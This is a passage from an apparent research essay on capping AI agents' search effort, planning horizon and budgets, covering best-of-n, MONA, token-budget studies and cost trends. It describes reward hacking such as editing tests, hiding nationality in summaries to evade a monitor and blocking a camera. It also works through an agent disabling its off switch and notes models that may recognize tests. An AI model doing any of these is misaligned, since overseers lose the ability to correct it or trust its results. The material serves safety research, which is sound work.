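A model can also compare options before it submits anything. *ChainSearch* (2026) observes that models often explore alternative paths while reasoning, reach dead ends and return to an earlier point. One attempt can therefore contain a small tree search that the harness records as a single candidate. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards only for outcomes was enough to produce backtracking and the exploration of alternative solutions.

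A monitor could try to count the alternatives in the written reasoning, but the count may vary for reasons unrelated to the task. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that in some models trained on both linear reasoning and reasoning that backtracks, the choice between them depended heavily on the first few tokens and correlated with irrelevant features of the wording. Two wordings of the same request could therefore lead to very different amounts of search.

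Language models can compare candidates without writing the comparison as text. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports evidence that language models often follow several lines of reasoning in parallel internally. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a model with 3.5 billion parameters that reasons in latent space. On multiple-choice questions, the model first spread probability over several answers, then tentatively favoured one, and either settled on it or switched. It switched in 32% of cases, which improved accuracy by 34%. When the researchers replaced plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones, the exploration became 54% shorter. They could follow this search because the answers formed a short, known list. Counting the plans an agent considers would be much harder because there is no such list of possible plans.

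### Search that training has absorbed

Training can remove the need to search at all. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained models to produce in one draw what best-of-n would select from many. They start from the exact distribution of best-of-n. If $\pi(y)$ is the base policy's probability of output $y$, and $F(y)$ is the share of its outputs that score no higher, then best-of-n returns $y$ with a probability of approximately

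$$n\,\pi(y)\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

when identical outputs are unlikely. Training then moves the model towards this distribution. On Gemma models, the method outperformed other reinforcement learning methods on several benchmarks.

Training a policy to match best-of-$n$ can also be repeated. Taking the best of $n$ draws from a policy that already matches best-of-$n$ is equivalent to taking the best of $n^2$ draws from the original. Sessa and colleagues therefore suggest comparing only two candidates at a time and updating the reference model as training proceeds. Ten perfect rounds would reproduce best-of-1,024 without comparing more than two outputs at a time. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an $n$ eventually over-optimizes the reward.

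In the running example, a model that perfectly reproduced best-of-1,000 would edit the tests in 63% of single attempts, and a counter would record one candidate each time. If the developer adopted the new model as the baseline, a test edit would score only 0.7 bits. A cap on candidates therefore has to specify the starting model and include the selection used in any later training.

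## How far ahead an agent plans and how hard it searches

A count of candidates doesn't measure how far into the future each candidate reaches. An agent might compare a thousand versions of its next command, or a thousand plans that each run for a week. Its search effort, the number of options it compares, is the same in both cases, but its planning horizon, how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing, is very different. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a dog that turns and runs when called because it expects a reward soon. The dog plausibly doesn't act for goals that are months away, but people do, for instance when they work hard now to get a holiday next year.

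### Discounting and the effective horizon

Reinforcement learning usually expresses the horizon through a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. If $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, the agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k.$$

When every reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is below 1, this sum equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, which researchers call the effective horizon. At $\gamma=0$ it is one step, so only the immediate reward counts. At 0.9 it is 10 steps, and at 0.99 it is 100.

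Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still affect an agent's choices. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its size, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance outweighs an immediate reward of 5. A designer who wants to guarantee that distant rewards have no effect has to exclude every reward after a fixed number of steps.

A longer horizon can make it worthwhile to avoid interruption. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and after each step there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. The agent could instead spend its first five steps disabling the switch, earning nothing and running the usual risk until it finishes. Working normally is worth $1/(1-0.99\gamma)$, while disabling the switch first is worth $(0.99\gamma)^5/(1-\gamma)$:

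| Effective horizon | Works normally | Disables the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| 100 steps | 50.3 | 90.4 |

Both agents know about the switch and earn the same rewards, but only the one with the longer horizon gains by disabling it. Similar arithmetic applies to resources. If ten steps of preparation earn no reward but double an agent's rewards from then on, preparing is worthwhile only when $2\gamma^{10}>1$, which means an effective horizon of more than about 15 steps.

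### Depth against breadth

An agent with ten options at each step can use 10,000 evaluations to examine every possible four-step plan ($10^4 = 10{,}000$) or 10,000 variants of a single step. If the options are equally likely under the baseline, the best result of either search scores about 13 bits, so Yudkowsky's measure doesn't distinguish the two searches.

The two searches carry different risks. A broad search over a short horizon finds ways to exploit flaws in the immediate score, such as the test edit, which raises the score at once. A deep search can find a plan whose first three steps don't raise the score, such as one that uses them to gain access to the server that runs the tests.

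Considering more plans at each step can't fully replace looking further ahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, prove this for beam search, a form of tree search that continues only a fixed number of the best-looking partial plans at each step. Suppose the beam keeps 100 plans. If 100 first moves look good but earn nothing, and one that looks poor leads to a large reward, the beam drops the only useful move at the first step. A wider beam also fails if there are more such misleading moves, while looking one step further can be enough to find the reward. This is a worst case, and in practice the scores used to rank partial plans often contain some information about later rewards.

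Their experiments show the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by following links through a database of facts. When the system chose the best-looking link at each step, accuracy fell quickly as questions required more links, and beam search helped only a little. Accuracy fell more slowly when the system simulated what would follow. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first choice, so early mistakes caused most of the loss in accuracy.

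The researchers then built FLARE, a planning method that simulates the consequences of possible actions, takes one, and plans again. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter model often outperformed GPT-4o when GPT-4o used step-by-step reasoning. A harness can therefore let an agent plan further ahead without changing the model, so a limit on planning imposed during training may not hold in deployment.

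Exhaustive lookahead soon becomes too expensive. With ten options per step, covering every 20-step plan takes $10^{20}$ evaluations. Agents can reach long horizons more cheaply by learning a value function $V$, an estimate of the total future reward from a given situation. An agent then picks the action with the highest

$$r + \gamma V(\text{next situation}).$$

An agent can choose an action with ten evaluations, and that choice can still reflect consequences a hundred steps away. A cap on candidates would barely constrain such an agent, as would be the case for a model trained to reproduce best-of-n.

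### Training an agent to optimize one step at a time

The most developed attempt to limit the horizon is MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are jointly necessary for the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximizes

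$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma=0$. The agent can still learn to take useful preparatory steps, but only because the overseer approves of them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash earned reward for writing correct tests for a programming problem, regardless of how much of the problem they covered, and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer, and then code that returned that answer. The model trained with MONA earned less of the visible reward but wrote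 code that did better on held-out tests.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described an English teacher's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh teacher with identical figures. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing, but changing the nationality in the application greatly reduced the model's score. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on its score.

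The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera then detects the box and ends the episode. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both in and collect the reward twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With accurate approval, a one-step agent did the task properly, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without hacking. This is direct evidence that a longer horizon can increase danger, though only in a toy world.

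### What MONA does not prevent

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. For example, a model in the programming environment could write good tests and then hard-code the expected answers in its solution. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long code. They argue that single-step hacks are often easier to detect, but the test edit in the running example would be a single-step hack if one step covered both of its tool calls.

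The overseer is another weak point. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. Basing approval on real outcomes can also bring back multi-step hacking. When the researchers let a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

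*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) later tested approval that the system itself has to learn. Heath first checked the original team's released results, without a full retraining, and confirmed 91.5% hacking with ordinary training and none with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. The best version produced no hacks, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. It had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Because this agent usually neither hacked nor did the task as intended, it gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

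In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, why a one-step agent wouldn't write trivial tests, since those are correct too. Lindner replied that the language model grading the tests probably also rewarded thoroughness, and that the team hadn't tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the extra reward for preparing a hack, but something else still has to favour honest work.

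Filan also raised an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer may imagine a plan's outcome and approve the plan without noticing its method. This is dangerous when the overseer correctly predicts the high reward but misses that the method is bad. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the preparation, and one who understands the whole plan will object. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to miss a bad method, but agreed that this could happen if a prediction market supplied the approval.

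Limiting the horizon may also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Filan was less pessimistic, since commentators could partly see the point of the move once it was played. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of another program that plays at a strong amateur level, to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner welcomed the idea and said the most important follow-up was to test MONA in realistic settings.

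MONA also depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step safely smaller than what an agent would need to do unacceptable damage. Lindner suggested that a developer might let an agent work for an hour and then judge its approach, whereas ordinary training would judge the result after a day. A one-step horizon can therefore include an hour of planning and action. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think monitoring and fixing individual hacks is enough. They developed it for later systems whose strategies people may not understand.

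### Why the horizon is hard to read

A finished language-model agent has no setting for its planning horizon. The harness can limit steps or time, but these limits don't determine which consequences affect the agent's choices. The discount factor used in training can also be a poor guide to the horizon. Heath's training code sets $\gamma=1$, which would suggest an infinite horizon, but it also cuts each run into pieces, which makes the horizon short.

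A model can also learn long-range behaviour from text. Its training data includes business plans, advice on saving for retirement and stories about people who prepare for years. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs. A model that learns from short episodes can likewise write a five-year plan when a user asks for one, and an agent can then carry it out. MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacking, but the model may still have long-term aims from another source.

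Episode length also doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents run a simulated startup for a year over hundreds of turns. Only three of the 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting capital of $200,000. The benchmark sets the episode length, so an agent that always took the contract with the highest immediate payment would also play for the full year, even if it considered only the next turn.

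METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how far ahead it plans. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, records how often a model succeeds at them, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take experts two hours, whether the model itself needs five minutes or a day.

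This measures capability, not how far ahead the model looks. An agent might complete a long programming task by repeatedly fixing whatever error appears next. Another might spend a minute choosing an investment for its value in 30 years. The two may rise together, because short-sighted choices hurt performance on some long tasks, but limiting one does not limit the other.

### Attempts to measure how far ahead models plan

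Researchers can look for planning in a model's written reasoning. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Another model, GPT-5, converted the reasoning before each move into a tree of the moves and replies the player had considered. The researchers analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models and checked GPT-5's trees against trees drawn by people.

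The models' deepest lines of play averaged 1.00 to 3.48 moves ahead, depending on the model, counting each player's moves separately. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for people playing the same game. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but once the researchers accounted for this breadth, depth didn't predict winning.

The models also seemed to make little use of the depth they had. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of predicting each choice from its tree. One scored only the positions immediately after the model's possible moves, while the other also used the later replies. The first method fitted every model better. It was the only one to predict correctly on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the second. Removing parts of the written reasoning supported the same conclusion. A monitor that counted how far ahead an agent's reasoning went would therefore have overestimated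 how far ahead the agent looked when choosing its moves.

These results cover one game and only models that show their full reasoning, which excludes proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also show why effort and horizon need separate measures. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger search trees and won more at high effort than at medium effort, but across the models the advantage came from broader trees.

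In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, known as probes, to predict a Qwen model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. One task was to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance, until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions the probe found an early hint of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching. The counting result shows that the model didn't work out the answer silently in advance, but distant consequences could still influence what an agent does.

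The measured horizon also varies by task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that when models generated text from an artificial grammar, their early computation carried information mainly about the next few tokens. When they had to find a path, the information reached further ahead. In many earlier studies, the researchers chose the distance to test. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes probes that tested four tokens ahead in GPT-2, and others that detected moves up to three ahead in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. A signal at the chosen distance shows that the model looks at least that far ahead, but not where its planning stops.

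None of these methods yet gives a number that a harness could enforce. They count tokens or moves in a game, but a cap on an agent would have to apply to consequences in the world. A count of tokens doesn't measure how far ahead a plan reaches, since a plan of a few hundred tokens can cover a decade.

### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

Some researchers would regulate how far ahead agents plan without waiting for an exact way to measure it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues single out long-term planning agents. They argue that if people give an advanced agent the goal of maximizing its reward and may at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control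 the resources needed to build them.

In a 2024 podcast interview with Cohen, Jakub Kraus gave the article's definition of such an agent: an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen reduced the argument to the claims that very advanced reinforcement learners will probably be good at maximizing reward and that truly maximizing it requires eliminating potential threats to it. As the hypothetical agent that disables its off switch shows, the horizon matters because the second claim fails when the reward ends before the threat can materialize.

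The reason for prohibiting these agents before they do anything wrong is that they are hard to test. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen worked, raises the problem of testing whether a system would escape human control without giving it the chance to do so. A simulated opportunity avoids that risk, but Cohen told Kraus that a sufficiently advanced agent could recognize the test and behave well until deployment. The think tank CFG likewise recommended a prohibition until developers know how to make such agents understandable and fully controllable.

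The definition depends on what a developer designed the algorithm to do, so a regulator wouldn't have to work out the planning horizon from a finished model. But it could miss an agent that learned long-term planning from text or gained it from a harness such as FLARE. Cohen accepted that the rule would stop some harmless systems. To decide which agents are capable enough to prohibit, he suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the training computation needed to produce them, though he called computation a crude measure. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He considered the language models of the time to be technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. The exemption has become harder to apply as developers have made reinforcement learning a larger part of training.

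An alternative to prohibition is to limit how far ahead an agent plans. Cohen described an earlier design of his in which an agent works with a person inside a sealed room and maximizes reward only for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing that happens outside can affect the reward. The agent may understand the outside world but has no incentive to change it. Cohen thought such a system could be built, though its isolation would make it inconvenient for many economic uses. The design also depends on the agent having no aim other than the reward.

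Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, shares the concern about long-term planning but objects to training computation as the criterion, because agents can gain much of their ability while running. Inference compute is also a problematic criterion, because it is unclear what counts as a single run when several copies can search in parallel and one run can reuse results saved from another. Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes autonomously. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of $T$ actions only once they knew that all sequences of up to $T-1$ actions carried very low risk.

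Actions are much easier to observe than planning horizons, and the rule would interrupt many plans that need a lot of steps. But it assumes that developers have already excluded individually harmful actions, which is difficult when a single command can do so many things. It also limits how long an agent acts without limiting how far ahead it plans. An agent copying records between spreadsheets could reach the limit without planning at all, while another could use its first permitted action to schedule a program that runs next year.

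## Why the same budget buys more from a more capable model

If a regulator capped the number of actions, as Osogami proposes, the same cap would let some agents do much more than others. One model may finish a job in 20 actions that another can't finish in 200. Caps on tokens, candidates or spending have the same weakness, and it grows as models improve.

### How training replaces search

Reinforcement learning is a kind of search. A model makes many attempts at many tasks, and training makes the kinds that earned reward more likely. The developer does that search once, and every later run starts from its results. A model trained to fix thousands of faulty programs may propose the right repair on its first try, while a weaker model tries a dozen wrong ones first. At the extreme, a model trained to reproduce the results of best-of-n sampling needs to generate only one candidate.

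Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, describes an AI system as having three budgets. The training budget goes to the model itself, the decision-time budget to proposing, searching and checking answers, and the context budget to getting relevant information to the model. Caps on tokens, steps or candidates mainly limit the decision-time budget. Qiu notes that reinforcement learning for reasoning changes the training budget and often lets a model use a larger decision-time budget effectively, so he recommends reporting both.

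Suppose two models attempt the same task, and each attempt succeeds independently, with a probability of 2% for the weaker model and 20% for the stronger one. Their chances of at least one success are:

| Attempts | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 49% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |

The weaker model would need about 110 attempts to match what the stronger one achieves in ten. To hold the stronger model to the weaker one's 18%, a cap would have to allow it

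$$\frac{\ln(1-0.18)}{\ln(1-0.20)} \approx 0.9$$

attempts. A single attempt already succeeds 20% of the time, so the only cap that would work is one that stops the agent from trying at all.

A more capable model also fails less often because of its own mistakes. If a task takes 20 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of its runs. If it also corrects half of its mistakes, it completes 60%, though the corrections take a few extra steps. A small improvement per step can therefore raise the completion rate a lot under the same step limit.

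The effect of greater capability on safety depends on which abilities improve. In the running example, best-of-12 returns a test edit 1.2% of the time. If a new model finds that edit in 1% of attempts instead of 0.1%, that chance rises to 11.4%. If the new model instead still finds the edit in 0.1% of attempts but repairs all the faults honestly in 5%, even best-of-1,000 would return a test edit only about 2% of the time, compared with 63% for the old model, because most of the attempts with full marks would be honest.

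### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has studied how much models gain from larger budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per run. The limits covered everything a model read and wrote, including its reasoning.

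Six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, attempted the five main benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, which grades answers in medical conversations

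The researchers added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 separate security challenges, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

On the main benchmarks, all the agents ran at high effort in the same simple loop. When an agent's history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary so the agent could continue. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

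Each model made ten runs per task. In five, the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other five, it learned only that the system had saved its answer. On tasks with right or wrong answers, a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the agent couldn't tell which.

McFadyen and colleagues then compared success at the budgets that evaluators usually allow with success at their own, larger budgets:

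| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the study less than doubled the usual budget there. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the budget limit. The result on HealthBench was more clearly flat, since a budget about 600 times as large barely changed the scores. The researchers caution that a different harness might have produced larger gains.

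Letting agents resubmit answers raised success on every main benchmark, from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when agents learned whether they were right and 9 when they didn't. A coding agent with a test suite gets this kind of feedback whenever it runs the tests, so limiting how often it can check its score might restrict its search more than limiting its tokens.

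Most runs without feedback never reached the token limit. On four of the five main benchmarks, at least 92% of these runs ended because the agent kept repeating itself. On the fifth, TerminalBench, about a third used up their tokens. A cap of several million tokens can therefore look strict but leave most runs unaffected.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models generally did better at the largest budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes to solve a task within its reach. Reliability is how often it solves such a task across repeated attempts.

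The table below converts their statistical estimates into the difference between the oldest and newest model on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty. It omits The Last Ones because that benchmark contains only one task.

| Benchmark | Reach (percentage points) | Tokens written per solved task | Reliability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | No clear change | +60.5 |
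| Security challenges | +48.8 | −75% | +21.8 |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | −33% | +14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | No clear change | +22.3 |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | −19% | +10.2 |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. The FrontierMath figures are rough because they rest on only 12 public problems, some of which may have appeared in the newer models' training data. The efficiency figures could understate progress because newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. However, the overall pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at tasks that every model could solve.

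The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to offset progress by tightening a cap. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar distinction in an economic model of AI research. The model numbers research tasks from 0 to 1, and AI can do those up to a point $\alpha$. If a developer spends $z$ units of compute on task $i$, the AI's output is

$$\begin{cases} \nu z & \text{if } i \le \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } i > \alpha \end{cases}$$

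where $\nu$ is efficiency. If $\nu$ rises tenfold, cutting the compute to a tenth brings output back to its old level. But if $\alpha$ rises, the AI can do tasks that were previously impossible at any budget, and only a budget of zero would undo that. Tadepalli argues that models without this distinction imply something implausible, namely that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

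Real tasks don't divide so sharply. A newly solvable task may take many tokens at first, so a tight cap could prevent models from solving it for a while. But newer models tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets on every benchmark in the reach table. They also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the security challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. These trends are based on six to ten models per benchmark.

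### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short runs that shared the same total budget. A task counted as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. At the full budget, ten short runs raised the average success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

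The total budget at which ten runs became the better choice also varied by benchmark. It was about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, where an agent answers questions without tools. On the other three benchmarks it was at least 5 million, because an agent that has to explore files or test code needs many tokens before it makes progress. These comparisons assume that someone can recognize the successful run, which is harder in medicine than in programming.

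A cap on tokens per run does little on question-answering tasks if the user can start more runs, so the cap has to cover all the runs together. Capping the number of runs tends to constrain newer models less, because they tended to gain less from extra runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, so a limit of one run would not have lowered their scores.

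The researchers measured capability by counting solved tasks, and did not test whether larger budgets led to more reward hacking. A model that solves more security challenges could be more useful to an attacker, but it would not necessarily attack anything during ordinary work. The study shows that equal budgets can allow very different results, and the models could probably achieve more than they did with its simple harness.

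### How fast the required compute falls

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about token caps. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort wrote about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with about 5 million. A cap of 10 million tokens for the whole test would have stopped o4-mini well short of that score without affecting GPT-5.2.

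The cost of that result fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2 cost more per token. Epoch AI gives several reasons why such costs fall. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and find ways to compute each token more cheaply. Better chips also help. Part of the apparent progress may come from measuring it with benchmarks, on which small models trained by imitation do especially well.

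Broader studies find similar or faster declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Competition and cheaper hardware can also lower prices, so they looked separately at open models, which have thin profit margins, and removed the effect of hardware to isolate the effect of better algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms alone lowered prices by a factor of about 3 per year. A cap in dollars would therefore loosen faster than a cap on computation.

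Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that prices fell 13-fold per year overall. For example, the cost per question of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents in early 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Prices fell fastest just after models first reached a given score, at 75-fold per year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. A spending cap meant to block an ability that models have only just acquired would therefore go out of date fastest.

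Other estimates concern the compute needed to train a model of a given ability:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reduction of 2 to 6 times per year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a median of about 10, within a range of 2 to 400, and calls its own method quite unreliable.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its high figure by giving subjective weights to different levels of ability.

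These figures apply to limits on training, and an engineer shouldn't use them to adjust a limit on tokens.

Contrary to the general picture, Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's data cover thousands of models, whereas Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a given score, which may explain part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed score fell, while the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year as the models grew and reasoned for longer.

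### Security agents under a spending limit

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested security agents under spending limits. With a limit of $2.10 per attempt on offensive challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 76.2% of the time. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper model with open weights, reached 86.4% at that limit and 76.1% at $0.80. It nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8 with less than half the money, so the same dollar limit restricted the two models differently.

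The effect of the limit also depended on the kind of work. On defensive investigations, raising DeepSeek's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 improved its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive work depends more on choosing the right searches and tools than on the amount of reasoning. They used different spending limits for offensive and defensive work, so the results don't show that a tighter cap would hurt attackers more than defenders.

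Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on the offensive challenges because it refused every one, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing about nine in ten. Caps based on those scores would be high for both models and would offer little protection if a user found a way around the refusals.

### Keeping a cap up to date

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of $f$ each year, a cap that starts at $C_0$ must shrink to

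$$\frac{C_0}{f^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years to keep blocking the same results. Starting from 10 million tokens, two years of progress at $f=3$ would require a cap of about 1.1 million, and at $f=10$ a cap of 100,000. With that much uncertainty, a schedule written in advance could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Tadepalli also finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

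Limits on training compute have the same problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to lower any threshold they set as developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute. But the commercial pressure would be to raise caps on agents, because developers give new models longer runs to take on harder tasks. They would ask for a higher cap just when the old one had become too loose.

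The alternative is to set each model's cap after testing it, which requires testing at more than one budget. Suppose two models each complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks with 1 million tokens, but with 10 million one completes 22% and the other 45%. Both would get the same cap if tested only at 1 million. Similarly, in the FrontierMath results, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the later ones kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance across a wide range of budgets and comparing models at matched budgets.

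A developer could run the model at several budgets, on ordinary work and on tasks that resemble the feared behaviour. The cap would be the largest budget at which success on the dangerous tasks stays acceptably low. If success is still rising at the highest budget tested, the results don't show that larger budgets are safe. During testing, the agent needs the same tools, feedback and number of parallel runs as in actual use, because each can change the result. A new model or a better harness would require a new test.

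Sometimes the test will show that no cap works, because the dangerous task, like the test edit in the running example, takes less effort than honest work. This becomes more likely as a model becomes more reliable, because it needs fewer attempts to succeed at either task.

### Whether limiting a model relative to itself is enough

A supporter of fixed caps could reply that a cap doesn't have to mean the same thing for every model. An agent will succeed less often with three attempts than with ten. In the opening example, cutting the limit from ten attempts to three lowers the weaker model's success rate from 18% to 6% and the stronger model's from 89% to 49%. A shorter run also limits how much the agent spends and how many actions it takes before someone reviews its work.

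The reply holds only if the cap restricts the model. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a cap of a million would have changed almost nothing. A cap that restricts both models may still restrict the stronger one proportionally less. In the opening example, the weaker model keeps about a third of its successes after the cut, while the stronger one keeps more than half.

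For someone worried about a particular harm, the success rate that remains under the cap matters more than the size of the reduction. If the task in the example were disabling a safety system, a 49% chance of success would be unacceptable even though it is down from 89%. A cap defined relative to each model's own ability would also permit a higher success rate with every generation. If the cap held each model to half its uncapped success rate on a harmful task, and that uncapped rate rose from 10% in one generation to 80% in a later one, the permitted rate would rise from 5% to 40%.

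## Divergence from a base policy

The caps discussed so far limit the resources an agent uses or how widely it searches, so a more capable agent achieves more under the same cap. A cap on divergence instead limits how far the agent's behaviour may move from that of a base policy, regardless of the resources it uses. If the base policy stays fixed, always editing the tests diverges from it by the same amount whether the agent is weak or strong.

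The usual measure is KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent produces behaviour $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the base policy does so with probability $\pi_0(y)$, it is

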